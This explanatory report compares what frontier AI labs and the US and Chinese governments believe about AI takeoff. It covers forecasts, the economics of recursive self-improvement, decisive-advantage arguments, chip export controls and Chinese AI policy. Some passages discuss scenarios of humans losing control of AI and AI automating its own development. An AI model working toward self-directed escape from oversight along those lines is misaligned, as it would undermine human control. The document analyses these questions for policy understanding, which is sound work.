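# Takeoff beliefs of frontier AI labs and their governments in the United States and China

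## What takeoff means and how to tell what an organisation believes about it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years. Leaders of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have expected a fast takeoff soon. The US and Chinese governments have mostly talked about industry, adoption and staying ahead of each other. A belief gap is a difference between what a country's leading labs and its government expect of takeoff.

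Such a gap can last even though lab heads and officials meet often, because they look at different evidence. A lab's staff work with new models before anyone outside does, while a ministry watches output, jobs and exports, which a takeoff inside a few data centres would not affect at first. Lab heads and officials are also responsible for different things, and they often use the same word for different events.

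Rival governments also have reason to care what an organisation believes about takeoff. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe advanced AI can do, rather than on what it could really do. A nuclear power that feared AI would soon let its rival disarm it in a first strike might attack to prevent that, even if AI never makes such a strike possible. Planners in Beijing therefore need to know what American lab heads expect and whether the president expects the same.

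The main organisations on the two sides are:

- Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose stated mission is to build AI of general human ability for everyone's benefit.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models.
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund and lets anyone download its models.
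- Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes the Qwen models.
- The White House: the president, his advisers and the offices around them.
- The American government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formally a division of the Commerce Department.
- The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, which sets the country's overall direction.
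- The State Council, China's cabinet, which turns that direction into plans for ministries and provinces.

### Four beliefs that people run together

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary, and the choice of definition affects the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to deploy the machines, was 2116.

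How fast progress goes after AGI is a separate forecast, and the terms used for it can also be misleading. Sarma and colleagues report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as taking minutes to days and a moderate one as taking months to years, so much of what lab leaders describe would count as moderate. The researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff by economic growth, and in his slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. This is slow only compared with faster takeoffs, and an official who says that AI will change things gradually almost certainly means something much slower.

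The most specific estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts takeoff at 18 months for a lab that works at full speed. Its takeoff period begins with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. It ends with AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), both about slowing AI development, adopt the group's figure, so they are not independent estimates. The period starts and ends somewhat earlier than takeoff in the usual sense, because AI that has automated programming may still lag people at other work, and AI that matches the best experts is not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

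Forecasters can change when they expect takeoff without changing how fast they expect it to be. In April 2026 the group's head, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for the end of the takeoff period also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected time between the two milestones hardly changed.

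A takeoff might give the leader a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms on every rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case for this from the writings of people who believe it. The argument is that once AI does the research, the best AI improves fastest, so a small lead grows. The leader turns that lead into weapons and defences, and can eventually neutralise opponents easily. Each step can fail, since rivals may copy or steal the methods, or progress may flatten before the lead becomes large. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the last step because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a nuclear power, and the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and keep other means of delivery. In his view, a country could go through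 a fast takeoff, come out far richer than its rival and still not dare to invade it.

A fourth question is how dangerous the process itself is. Amadori and colleagues find that people who fear human extinction and people who expect the winner of the AI race to dominate the world largely agree about how fast and how far AI will progress, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control the result. The same forecast of speed can therefore be used to argue for racing to build AI or for halting its development.

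Suppose that an official in an economics ministry and the head of a lab both expect AGI in 2029. The official thinks that progress afterwards will take decades, because power stations, chip factories and experiments take time. The official expects a country that is a year behind to lose some sales, and worries about fraud, faulty products and lost jobs. The lab head expects superintelligence within a year of AGI, thinks that a nine-month lead would settle the contest with China, and sees a one in ten chance that humans lose control. The two would appear to agree if asked only for a date, but the official would want training schemes and export promotion, while the lab head would want guarded data centres and perhaps a treaty. If the lab head stopped believing that a lead would be decisive but kept the other beliefs, most of the strategic case for racing would disappear, but the risk of losing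 control would still be a reason to slow down.

The official has what may be called an adoption framing, in which AI is a general technology whose value comes from spreading it through the economy rather than from reaching a threshold first. Some historical evidence supports this view. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that past technological revolutions favoured the powers that spread a technology widely over those that invented it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and very capable AI might remove obstacles to its own use. An official can hold an adoption framing and still expect AGI soon, since AGI could arrive by 2030 without having a large effect on jobs until 2045.

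### How AI could speed up its own development

Belief in a fast takeoff rests mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce more capable AI with the same computing power (compute). That AI then helps with further research, and the cycle repeats.

Such a loop does not have to keep speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, shows that even fully automated research can slow down, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find. Automated research could also run short of chips for experiments, good data or, if AI can't judge what is worth trying, human judgement. The paper cites an estimate that experiments used about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

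Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the difficulty as whether research labour can substitute for computing power. A lab that gained a hundred thousand AI researchers overnight but no new chips would progress much faster if their thinking could replace experiments. If every idea needed a large test run, the new researchers would have to wait for computing time and the feedback loop would die out. Their analysis of labs' spending data was inconclusive.

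Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem to a product of three responses, each the percentage change in one thing for a one per cent change in another:

(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

If the product exceeds one, progress accelerates even with no extra people or chips. The economists put the first term at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise AI research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain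 itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9 per cent. They reached it by comparing Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive with the 16 index points that the company's models had gained since February 2025. People tend to overestimate such gains, and engineers' labour is only part of research, so 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole. But it is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, and by November 2026 the evaluator METR had found faster progress at Anthropic, most likely because AI was helping with the research. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for ruling a takeoff in or out.

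The same work raises the possibility that the loop might run only for tasks a computer can check, such as code, mathematics and the tuning of algorithms, and not for messier work. Researchers would then see an acceleration that hardly showed in the economy. This could help explain the belief gap, since a lab and a ministry could each accurately report what they saw and still disagree.

### Words, documents and costly acts

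Outsiders have to infer an organisation's expectations from its public statements, formal documents and actions that require sacrifice, each of which can mislead. A stated belief is what the organisation says it expects, while a revealed belief is what its spending, its rules and the risks it takes imply it expects.

Public statements are plentiful and easy to make. Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That timeline is clear, but a date alone implies nothing about takeoff, and a company that forecasts great power for its product is also advertising it. Private conversations offer a partial check. Kokotajlo reports that some lab researchers give the same very short timelines in private, which makes pure salesmanship less likely in their case, but he gives their forecasts limited weight because many of their colleagues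 expect a longer wait.

Official language can carry even less meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as replacing one term with another. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the government adopted the term before it had one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order by itself is no evidence that Washington believed superintelligence had arrived, though a foreign analyst who took the term literally would conclude that it did.

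Formal documents usually deserve more weight, because several people have to agree to them and others then act on them. Anthropic's safety policy treats AI that can do AI research on its own as a threshold for stronger safeguards, so the company took recursive self-improvement seriously enough to write a rule about it. But a document can hide disagreement among its drafters, or remain in place after the view behind it has changed. Some documents are also kept from the public. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it.

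Spending is harder to fake than stated beliefs. Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion that large technology firms planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025 as an implicit forecast. How a lab divides its budget may reveal more than the total. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a firm's spending on each research input reflects its belief about what more of that input would yield. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, and the labs do not publish the figures needed to check this, but a company would not shift scarce chips this way unless it thought AI was useful for research.

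Spending is also imperfect evidence of what an organisation believes. Firms may build data centres because they fear falling behind a competitor, or because they have few better uses for their cash. A firm that gives a fast takeoff one chance in ten may also spend as if it were certain, if missing it would mean ruin. Government rules are similarly ambiguous. American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools fit a belief in imminent takeoff, but they fit ordinary military caution and industrial rivalry just as well. A lab's secrecy might protect a decisive lead or merely a trade secret, and it also hides the evidence an outsider would need to tell which.

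The most useful actions to look at are those an organisation would take under one belief about takeoff but not another. An organisation that expects a race to a threshold would keep scarce chips for research, even if it lost customers, and guard its finished models closely. One that thinks adoption matters most would sell widely and subsidise users. Inaction is weaker evidence, since a government may share a lab's fears but lack the votes, staff or legal power to act on them.

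### Whose belief it is

"The government believes" is shorthand, because in Washington the Commerce Department, the military, the intelligence agencies, Congress and the president's advisers can all hold different views, and the president can overrule many of them or change his mind. The lines between these bodies can also be blurred. CAISSI is on paper an independent division of Commerce, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its testers may know a good deal about the newest models, but outsiders cannot tell whether they expect a takeoff, or whether the president would hear of it if they did.

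In China the Party leadership ranks above the State Council, but a State Council plan also reflects the priorities of the ministries that helped write it. Provincial governments have their own reasons to favour local industry. A scientist who advises the leadership may warn of superintelligence without persuading anyone who signs the plans.

Labs are not uniform either. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. A chief executive also has to speak to investors, regulators and recruits. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies that aim for superintelligence, but they cite a news report that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. Wu was stating an aim rather than a forecast, and AGI is not the same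 as superintelligence. He could hold that aim and still expect a slow takeoff, while the managers who run Alibaba's shops and data centres could be planning for no takeoff.

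## 2023–2024: Washington comes close to the labs' view

In the last two years of Joe Biden's presidency, the officials who handled AI came to believe there was a real possibility of very powerful AI within a few years. They acted on this belief mainly by restricting chips. Their views moved closer to the labs' views on timelines than on takeoff.

### What lab leaders forecast

In a 2023 pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted to potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This describes a decisive advantage for a company rather than a country, and Anthropic was using the prediction to raise money. OpenAI announced in the same year that it aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, which suggests it thought it might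 need the solution by then. However, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI never gave the project the fifth of its computing power that it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises his plan for what democracies should do with it. Allied democracies would build the technology quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies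 would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". These are timelines, and Altman's phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" leaves him some room to decide what counts as AGI.

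The most complete statement of the fast-takeoff view came from outside the labs, in "Situational Awareness", which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected AI to speed up its own development soon afterwards. In that case "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. He thought the leader's military advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, a claim that James Fearon disputes. He argued that the United States should offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win.

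Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe Aschenbrenner's text as reportedly influential in American policy circles. It gave officials a full argument for chip controls, which they had first imposed 20 months before it appeared. Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its size at over $1.5 billion. He therefore profits if others come to share his forecast, though he has also bet on it himself.

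### How the ideas reached the White House

The labs' research persuaded some future officials before the labs' chief executives did. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict who became Biden's special adviser on AI, says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he singles out a 2020 paper by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. It described scaling laws, regularities in how a model's performance improves with more computing power and data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that May, seemed to confirm them. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

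In 2021 he joined a small White House group that shared this view and included Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Transformer traces part of the network to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, and to Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, had once given OpenAI $30 million, and had close ties to Anthropic. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. Buchanan says the group believed in 2021 that AI would keep improving with more computing power, and that it would matter for cyber operations and for competition with China. Someone who expected a slow takeoff could have held these fairly modest beliefs.

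Talk of AGI spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently became popular in policy circles. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the leaders of all the frontier labs. In a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that he had also consulted sceptical technologists, investors and academics, and that live demonstrations had impressed him more than descriptions. Officials needed these meetings more than they had with nuclear weapons or space flight, because private companies had done most of the work on AI.

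Sullivan was not fully convinced of the labs' view. *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) described a spectrum of expert opinion. At one end, experts expected AI capabilities to keep building on themselves, with huge effects "well within this decade". At the other, they expected progress to level off and most of the value to come from applying existing capabilities. He said that the government had to be ready for every point in between. Looking back in 2025, he called powerful AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for, but said it was not certain even by 2030. He also admitted that he struggled with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement.

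So the labs had convinced the most senior official involved that their timeline might be right, without giving him much understanding of how a fast takeoff would work. His position was a reasonable response to disagreement among experts. But an official who plans for the full range of scenarios will tend to choose measures useful at both ends, and may have little prepared for the extreme case.

### The claim that firms sold Washington a race

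Transformer offers a competing account, in which technology companies promoted a race with China because it served their interests. In 2017 Altman sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, warning American spy agencies that China was already running an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded the warning was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

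This account has some merit. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the case for racing depends partly on the assumption that somebody else is racing or soon will be, and companies kept making that claim whether or not they had good evidence about China. The account also explains why the same warning appeared in arguments for defence contracts, public subsidies and lighter regulation.

It does much less to explain the chip controls. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fought the controls and lost a large market because of them. Anthropic supported tighter controls and stood to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but it was a small company in 2022, and the officials who wrote the rules had held their views since before it existed. The firms also promoted different ideas of the race with China. Scale AI wanted the US military to adopt AI faster than China's. Amodei wanted democracies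 to reach powerful AI first. Nvidia wanted the world to buy American chips, which meant selling to China too. Officials still had to choose among these goals, and Biden's team mostly chose the one closest to Amodei's.

### The memorandum of October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, was his administration's main statement on AI and national security. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance. It comes closest to a forecast when it says that the forces behind recent progress, namely better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger sets of training data, "show little sign of abating". The policy section adds that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". The memorandum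 sets no date for AGI and does not predict that progress will speed up. At a briefing the day before the signing, recorded in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), an official said that frontier AI was "poised to shape" geopolitical, military and intelligence competition, a strong claim about AI's importance that is compatible with a slow takeoff.

The memorandum served as a charter for the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Commerce Department's present AI testing centre. The institute became the labs' main point of contact with the government and had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. Buchanan says the labs had asked for this kind of help because the government knew more about biological weapons than they did. The testers were to check whether a model could assist cyberattacks or the making of biological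 and chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts by itself. They were also to check whether it could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". This last test is the closest the memorandum comes to recursive self-improvement, and there would be little reason to run it on "current and near-future" systems without some expectation that AI might soon build AI. If the institute found a serious danger, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it could not delay the release.

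Other agencies were to run classified tests, also voluntary for the labs. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop a way to rapidly test whether models could help with offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy had the same time to do this for nuclear and radiological risks, and then had to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of getting access to it. Its testers would also modify models to see what a skilled attacker might get out of them. A plan for chemical and biological testing was due after 210 days, and a pilot project after 270. The 30-day limit suggests that officials expected models to change quickly. But if a model could help an amateur build a weapon, all of this testing would have been justified even without further progress.

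Biden declared that the United States had to keep making the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced data centres. He told his chief of staff's office to speed up permits for this work and for the clean power stations, transmission lines and fibre-optic cables it needs. Sullivan said in his speech that the country risked falling behind without tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power in the next few years. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. This is probably the best evidence in the package that officials expected rapid progress, because it is hard to see why anyone would want so much power so soon without expecting AI's need for computing power to keep growing fast. In the same part of the memorandum, Biden also told the National Science Foundation to share computing power with universities and nonprofits, which a government that wanted to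 concentrate its resources on reaching a threshold would be less likely to do.

The talent provisions made it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreigners work in the United States and ordered officials to look for ways to process their visas faster. Immigrant researchers are useful to a country whether it expects AGI in three years or in thirty.

The measures against spying are harder to interpret. Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities within 90 days and a list of weak points in the AI supply chain within 180. He also told the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or "critical technical artifacts", a new term for information that makes it much cheaper to copy or use a model. The most important of these are the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who believes in a decisive lead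 should worry about weights, because a thief who copied them would erase much of that lead at once. But ordinary trade secrets also deserve protection, and the government offered the labs warnings and assistance without requiring them to meet a security standard.

Much of the rest was about getting agencies to use AI, which fits an adoption framing well. Departments had to revise their hiring rules, appoint chief AI officers and keep inventories of their riskier uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Miller and Lennett (2024) reported in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* that the administration said the memo was meant to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI". Sullivan's main fear in his speech was that America would have the best models but a rival would put its own to use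 faster. Departments were to report on their progress every year for at least five years, a normal bureaucratic schedule that would be strange if officials expected a takeoff during that time.

Most of the deadlines fell after Biden left office, as AIP, a federation of physics societies, noted at the time. Even the 90-day orders came due on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump's inauguration. Trump did not discard the memorandum, but he could decide whether its tests happened.

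In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. But Sullivan thought most members of Congress still lacked a sense of urgency about AI.

### The chip rules as revealed belief

The chip controls cost the United States more than anything in the memorandum did, so they should be better evidence of what officials believed. On 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the administration barred American firms such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a hard-to-get licence. It also restricted chipmaking tools and the Americans who worked with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) called this the government's most substantial single move yet against China's technological capabilities, and a choice in an old argument over whether to damage those capabilities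 now or keep selling and preserve leverage for later.

Someone will want export controls to hurt China now if they think the next few years will decide the contest, or if they think US leverage will disappear anyway. Chhabra made the second argument to ChinaTalk in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, saying that controls on chipmaking tools had to work before China could make its own. This argument relies on a forecast about Chinese industry and doesn't require one about AGI.

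Buchanan also says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions". He recalls that when officials justified them, they talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking before very powerful AI. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) quotes a rationale between these, that frontier AI would bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages. Officials did at least consider AGI. In 2022, Sullivan held a classified exercise in the Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might go. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a digest of press reports, the possible outcomes included trade wars, armed conflict and the arrival of AGI.

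The first controls also had large gaps. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out to Buchanan that sales of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls took effect. Washington could have claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made tools containing American technology, as it did for chips, but it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead. Controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need came a couple of years later. Buchanan wanted to go further and faster, and he attributes the delay to the many agencies involved and the other concerns Sullivan had to balance. The gaps are therefore stronger evidence of how much influence the people who cared most about AI had than of what those people expected.

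In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which limited sales of AI chips to most countries. Part of the aim was to stop China from buying the chips through third countries, as The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* explains. That aim is ordinary enforcement, but the rule also restricted buyers in friendly countries, who are the customers America should want under an adoption framing. According to TIME, OpenAI's new o3 model had just led many people in Washington and Silicon Valley to expect AGI sooner. Gregory Allen, an analyst who supported the rule, said, "It matters a lot that the United States gets there before China". The administration also put export controls on some AI models, which the Trump administration is not enforcing, according to ChinaTalk.

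Experts still disagree about whether controls this strict make sense without a belief in imminent superintelligence. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that they do not, because they shut American firms out of the largest chip market for an uncertain gain. Its claim that progress had levelled off has not held up, but its argument about what follows if superintelligence isn't imminent doesn't depend on that claim. Buchanan is surely right that military caution alone would justify some controls, but how much money and goodwill to give up for them depends heavily on whether the timeline is short. Military caution is enough to explain the 2022 rules, but the diffusion rule is much easier to explain if the officials who wrote it thought the next few years might be decisive.

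### Buchanan's account and the objection to it

In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (March 2025), Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* asked Buchanan what the administration had been expecting. Buchanan said that the White House had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after Biden's term and that the next administration would have to deal with. Klein, frustrated, asked why the government had done so little if the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. It had made almost everything voluntary and required only that labs share safety data. Buchanan later said that one chief executive had estimated that complying took one employee about one working day a year.

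Buchanan replied that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He saw no contradiction in expecting AGI soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said that chip controls were a good idea in nearly any future and gave the government more time, and that the AI Safety Institute would give his successors something to work with. Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought his reply showed that officials did not really grasp the stakes. One argued that even a ten per cent chance of superintelligence by 2028 would call for drastic action, and that officials who understood this would have nationalised the labs or banned the work. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, agreed that AGI would matter greatly but thought that Klein was far too certain it was close.

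Buchanan's reply works for 2022, when nobody knew what rules to write, but it is weaker for late 2024. The administration had no agreed plan visible to outsiders for what to do if a lab reported that its AI was doing most of its research, and it could have made one without a new law or much certainty. The chip controls had also shown that a few determined officials could push through an expensive policy before most people cared about AI. The LessWrong reader's test is too strict, though, because a president who gives superintelligence a one in ten chance may still doubt that nationalising the labs would make it safer.

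Buchanan's account also comes from one believer looking back after events had gone as he expected, and he disclosed to ChinaTalk that he now advises Anthropic and other companies. Sullivan, who had far more power, said in October 2024 that AI might be about to plateau. For nearly all of Buchanan's time in the White House, the AI tools that the labs sold to the public were not available on government computers, even unclassified ones, so most of the officials planning for the technology could not use it at work.

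## Up to 2024: Chinese labs aim at AGI while Beijing plans for industry

While Biden's officials were writing their chip rules, the Chinese government was following an AI plan from 2017. The State Council issued it in July of that year, after a DeepMind program had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the targets of this New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan:

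| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

One trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. The State Council wanted AI in factories, hospitals, farms, cities and the armed forces, and hoped it would help China care for an ageing population and keep public order. It also wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China, but none of its targets was a level of AI that would end the competition.

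Chan (2026) finds in *Does China care about AGI?* that the plan mentions general AI only once, in passing. The mention comes at the end of an entry on big data, in a list of research topics that includes swarm intelligence and quantum computing. DigiChina's translators translated it as "common AI data models", which few readers would connect with AGI. The drafters did hope for systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but these were to be hybrids of people and machines.

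Beijing's funding was also modest. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a 2025 debate between a fictional Believer and Skeptic, puts spending on the government's AI "megaproject" at $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

### One sentence, two readings

According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Party officials, first promoted general AI (通用人工智能) in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. At a meeting on the economy chaired by Xi Jinping, the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing general AI, create a good environment for innovation and guard against risks. In the state broadcaster CGTN's report, *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), the passage on AI comes straight after those on electric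 cars, charging points and the power grid.

The first two characters of the term mean "general" or "in common use", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Heide notes that translators render it as "AGI", "general AI" or "general-purpose AI", depending on context. CGTN used "general artificial intelligence", while the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI".

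A provincial official who took the term to mean general-purpose AI would have read the sentence as an instruction to help companies build models like the one behind ChatGPT, which can write, translate and program. A good environment for innovation would then mean cheap computing power, shared data and money for start-ups. The risks would be fraud, false information and answers that the Party wanted to censor.

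An official who took it to mean AGI would have concluded that the leadership wanted machines able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Building them might require putting the country's best chips and scientists into a few labs, and the risks would include losing control of the machines. But the sentence contains no date and nothing about how fast progress would go after AGI, so under either translation it is not evidence that the Politburo expected a takeoff.

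The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the term in a follow-up article. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both think the article points to the modest meaning, because it contrasts general AI with specialised AI for particular tasks. The passage Chan quotes is less clear, because it equates general AI with "strong AI", which generalises as a person does and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. This is close to AGI, although the passage's example, a system that combines text, images and speech, would also fit the chatbots of the time. *What Is Worth Noting in the Politburo Meeting?* (2023), which the broker Zheshang Securities published for Chinese investors on the day of the meeting, contains a similar mixture. It defines the term as machines that think like people, then recommends smart cars, smart homes and household appliances.

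Officials' next steps fit the general-purpose reading better. Beijing's city government planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to collect training data for companies to share. It also wanted regulators to assess any model that could sway public opinion on a large scale. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included general AI in a funding round with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the ministry's projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about a tenth as many as a hedge fund in Hangzhou already had.

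The city's measures contain one hint of a larger ambition. Heide points out that they encouraged work on "intent alignment", or getting AI to do what people intend, which was a central concern at OpenAI and similar labs. Someone who helped draft the measures had evidently been reading those labs' research.

### Liang Wenfeng's two interviews

The hedge fund was High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded DeepSeek. He gave only two interviews before 2025, both to the Chinese outlet Waves. In May 2023 he told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, "We're going to do AGI". He suspected that human thought largely took place in language and that, if so, language models might lead to human-like intelligence. He said he was motivated by curiosity and probably could not find a commercial reason for the work.

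Liang was just as direct in July 2024, when he said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that "our destination is AGI". Chan notes that Liang used the English letters, which avoids the translation problem. Asked when AGI would arrive, Liang said that it could take two, five or ten years but would happen "in our lifetimes", and that his staff did not agree on how to reach it. Dario Amodei's "as early as 2026" matches the earliest date in Liang's range of 2026 to 2034, so Liang did not rule out the American labs' dates, but he was much less committed to them.

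He also said little about what would follow. He came closest to a theory of takeoff when he said that mathematics and code are closed systems with checkable answers, in which AI can teach itself to a high level, but he did not say that such an AI would take over DeepSeek's research. When the interviewer asked about the "end game" for large models, he described an ordinary industry, with specialised companies supplying models and others building products on them.

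Liang also did not believe that any company could gain a decisive lead. In 2023 he said that no firm, large or small, could easily gain a crushing technical advantage in a short time. That same year, Anthropic told investors that the leading companies might soon be impossible to catch. In 2024 Liang called the protection that secrecy gives a company "temporary" and said that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up.

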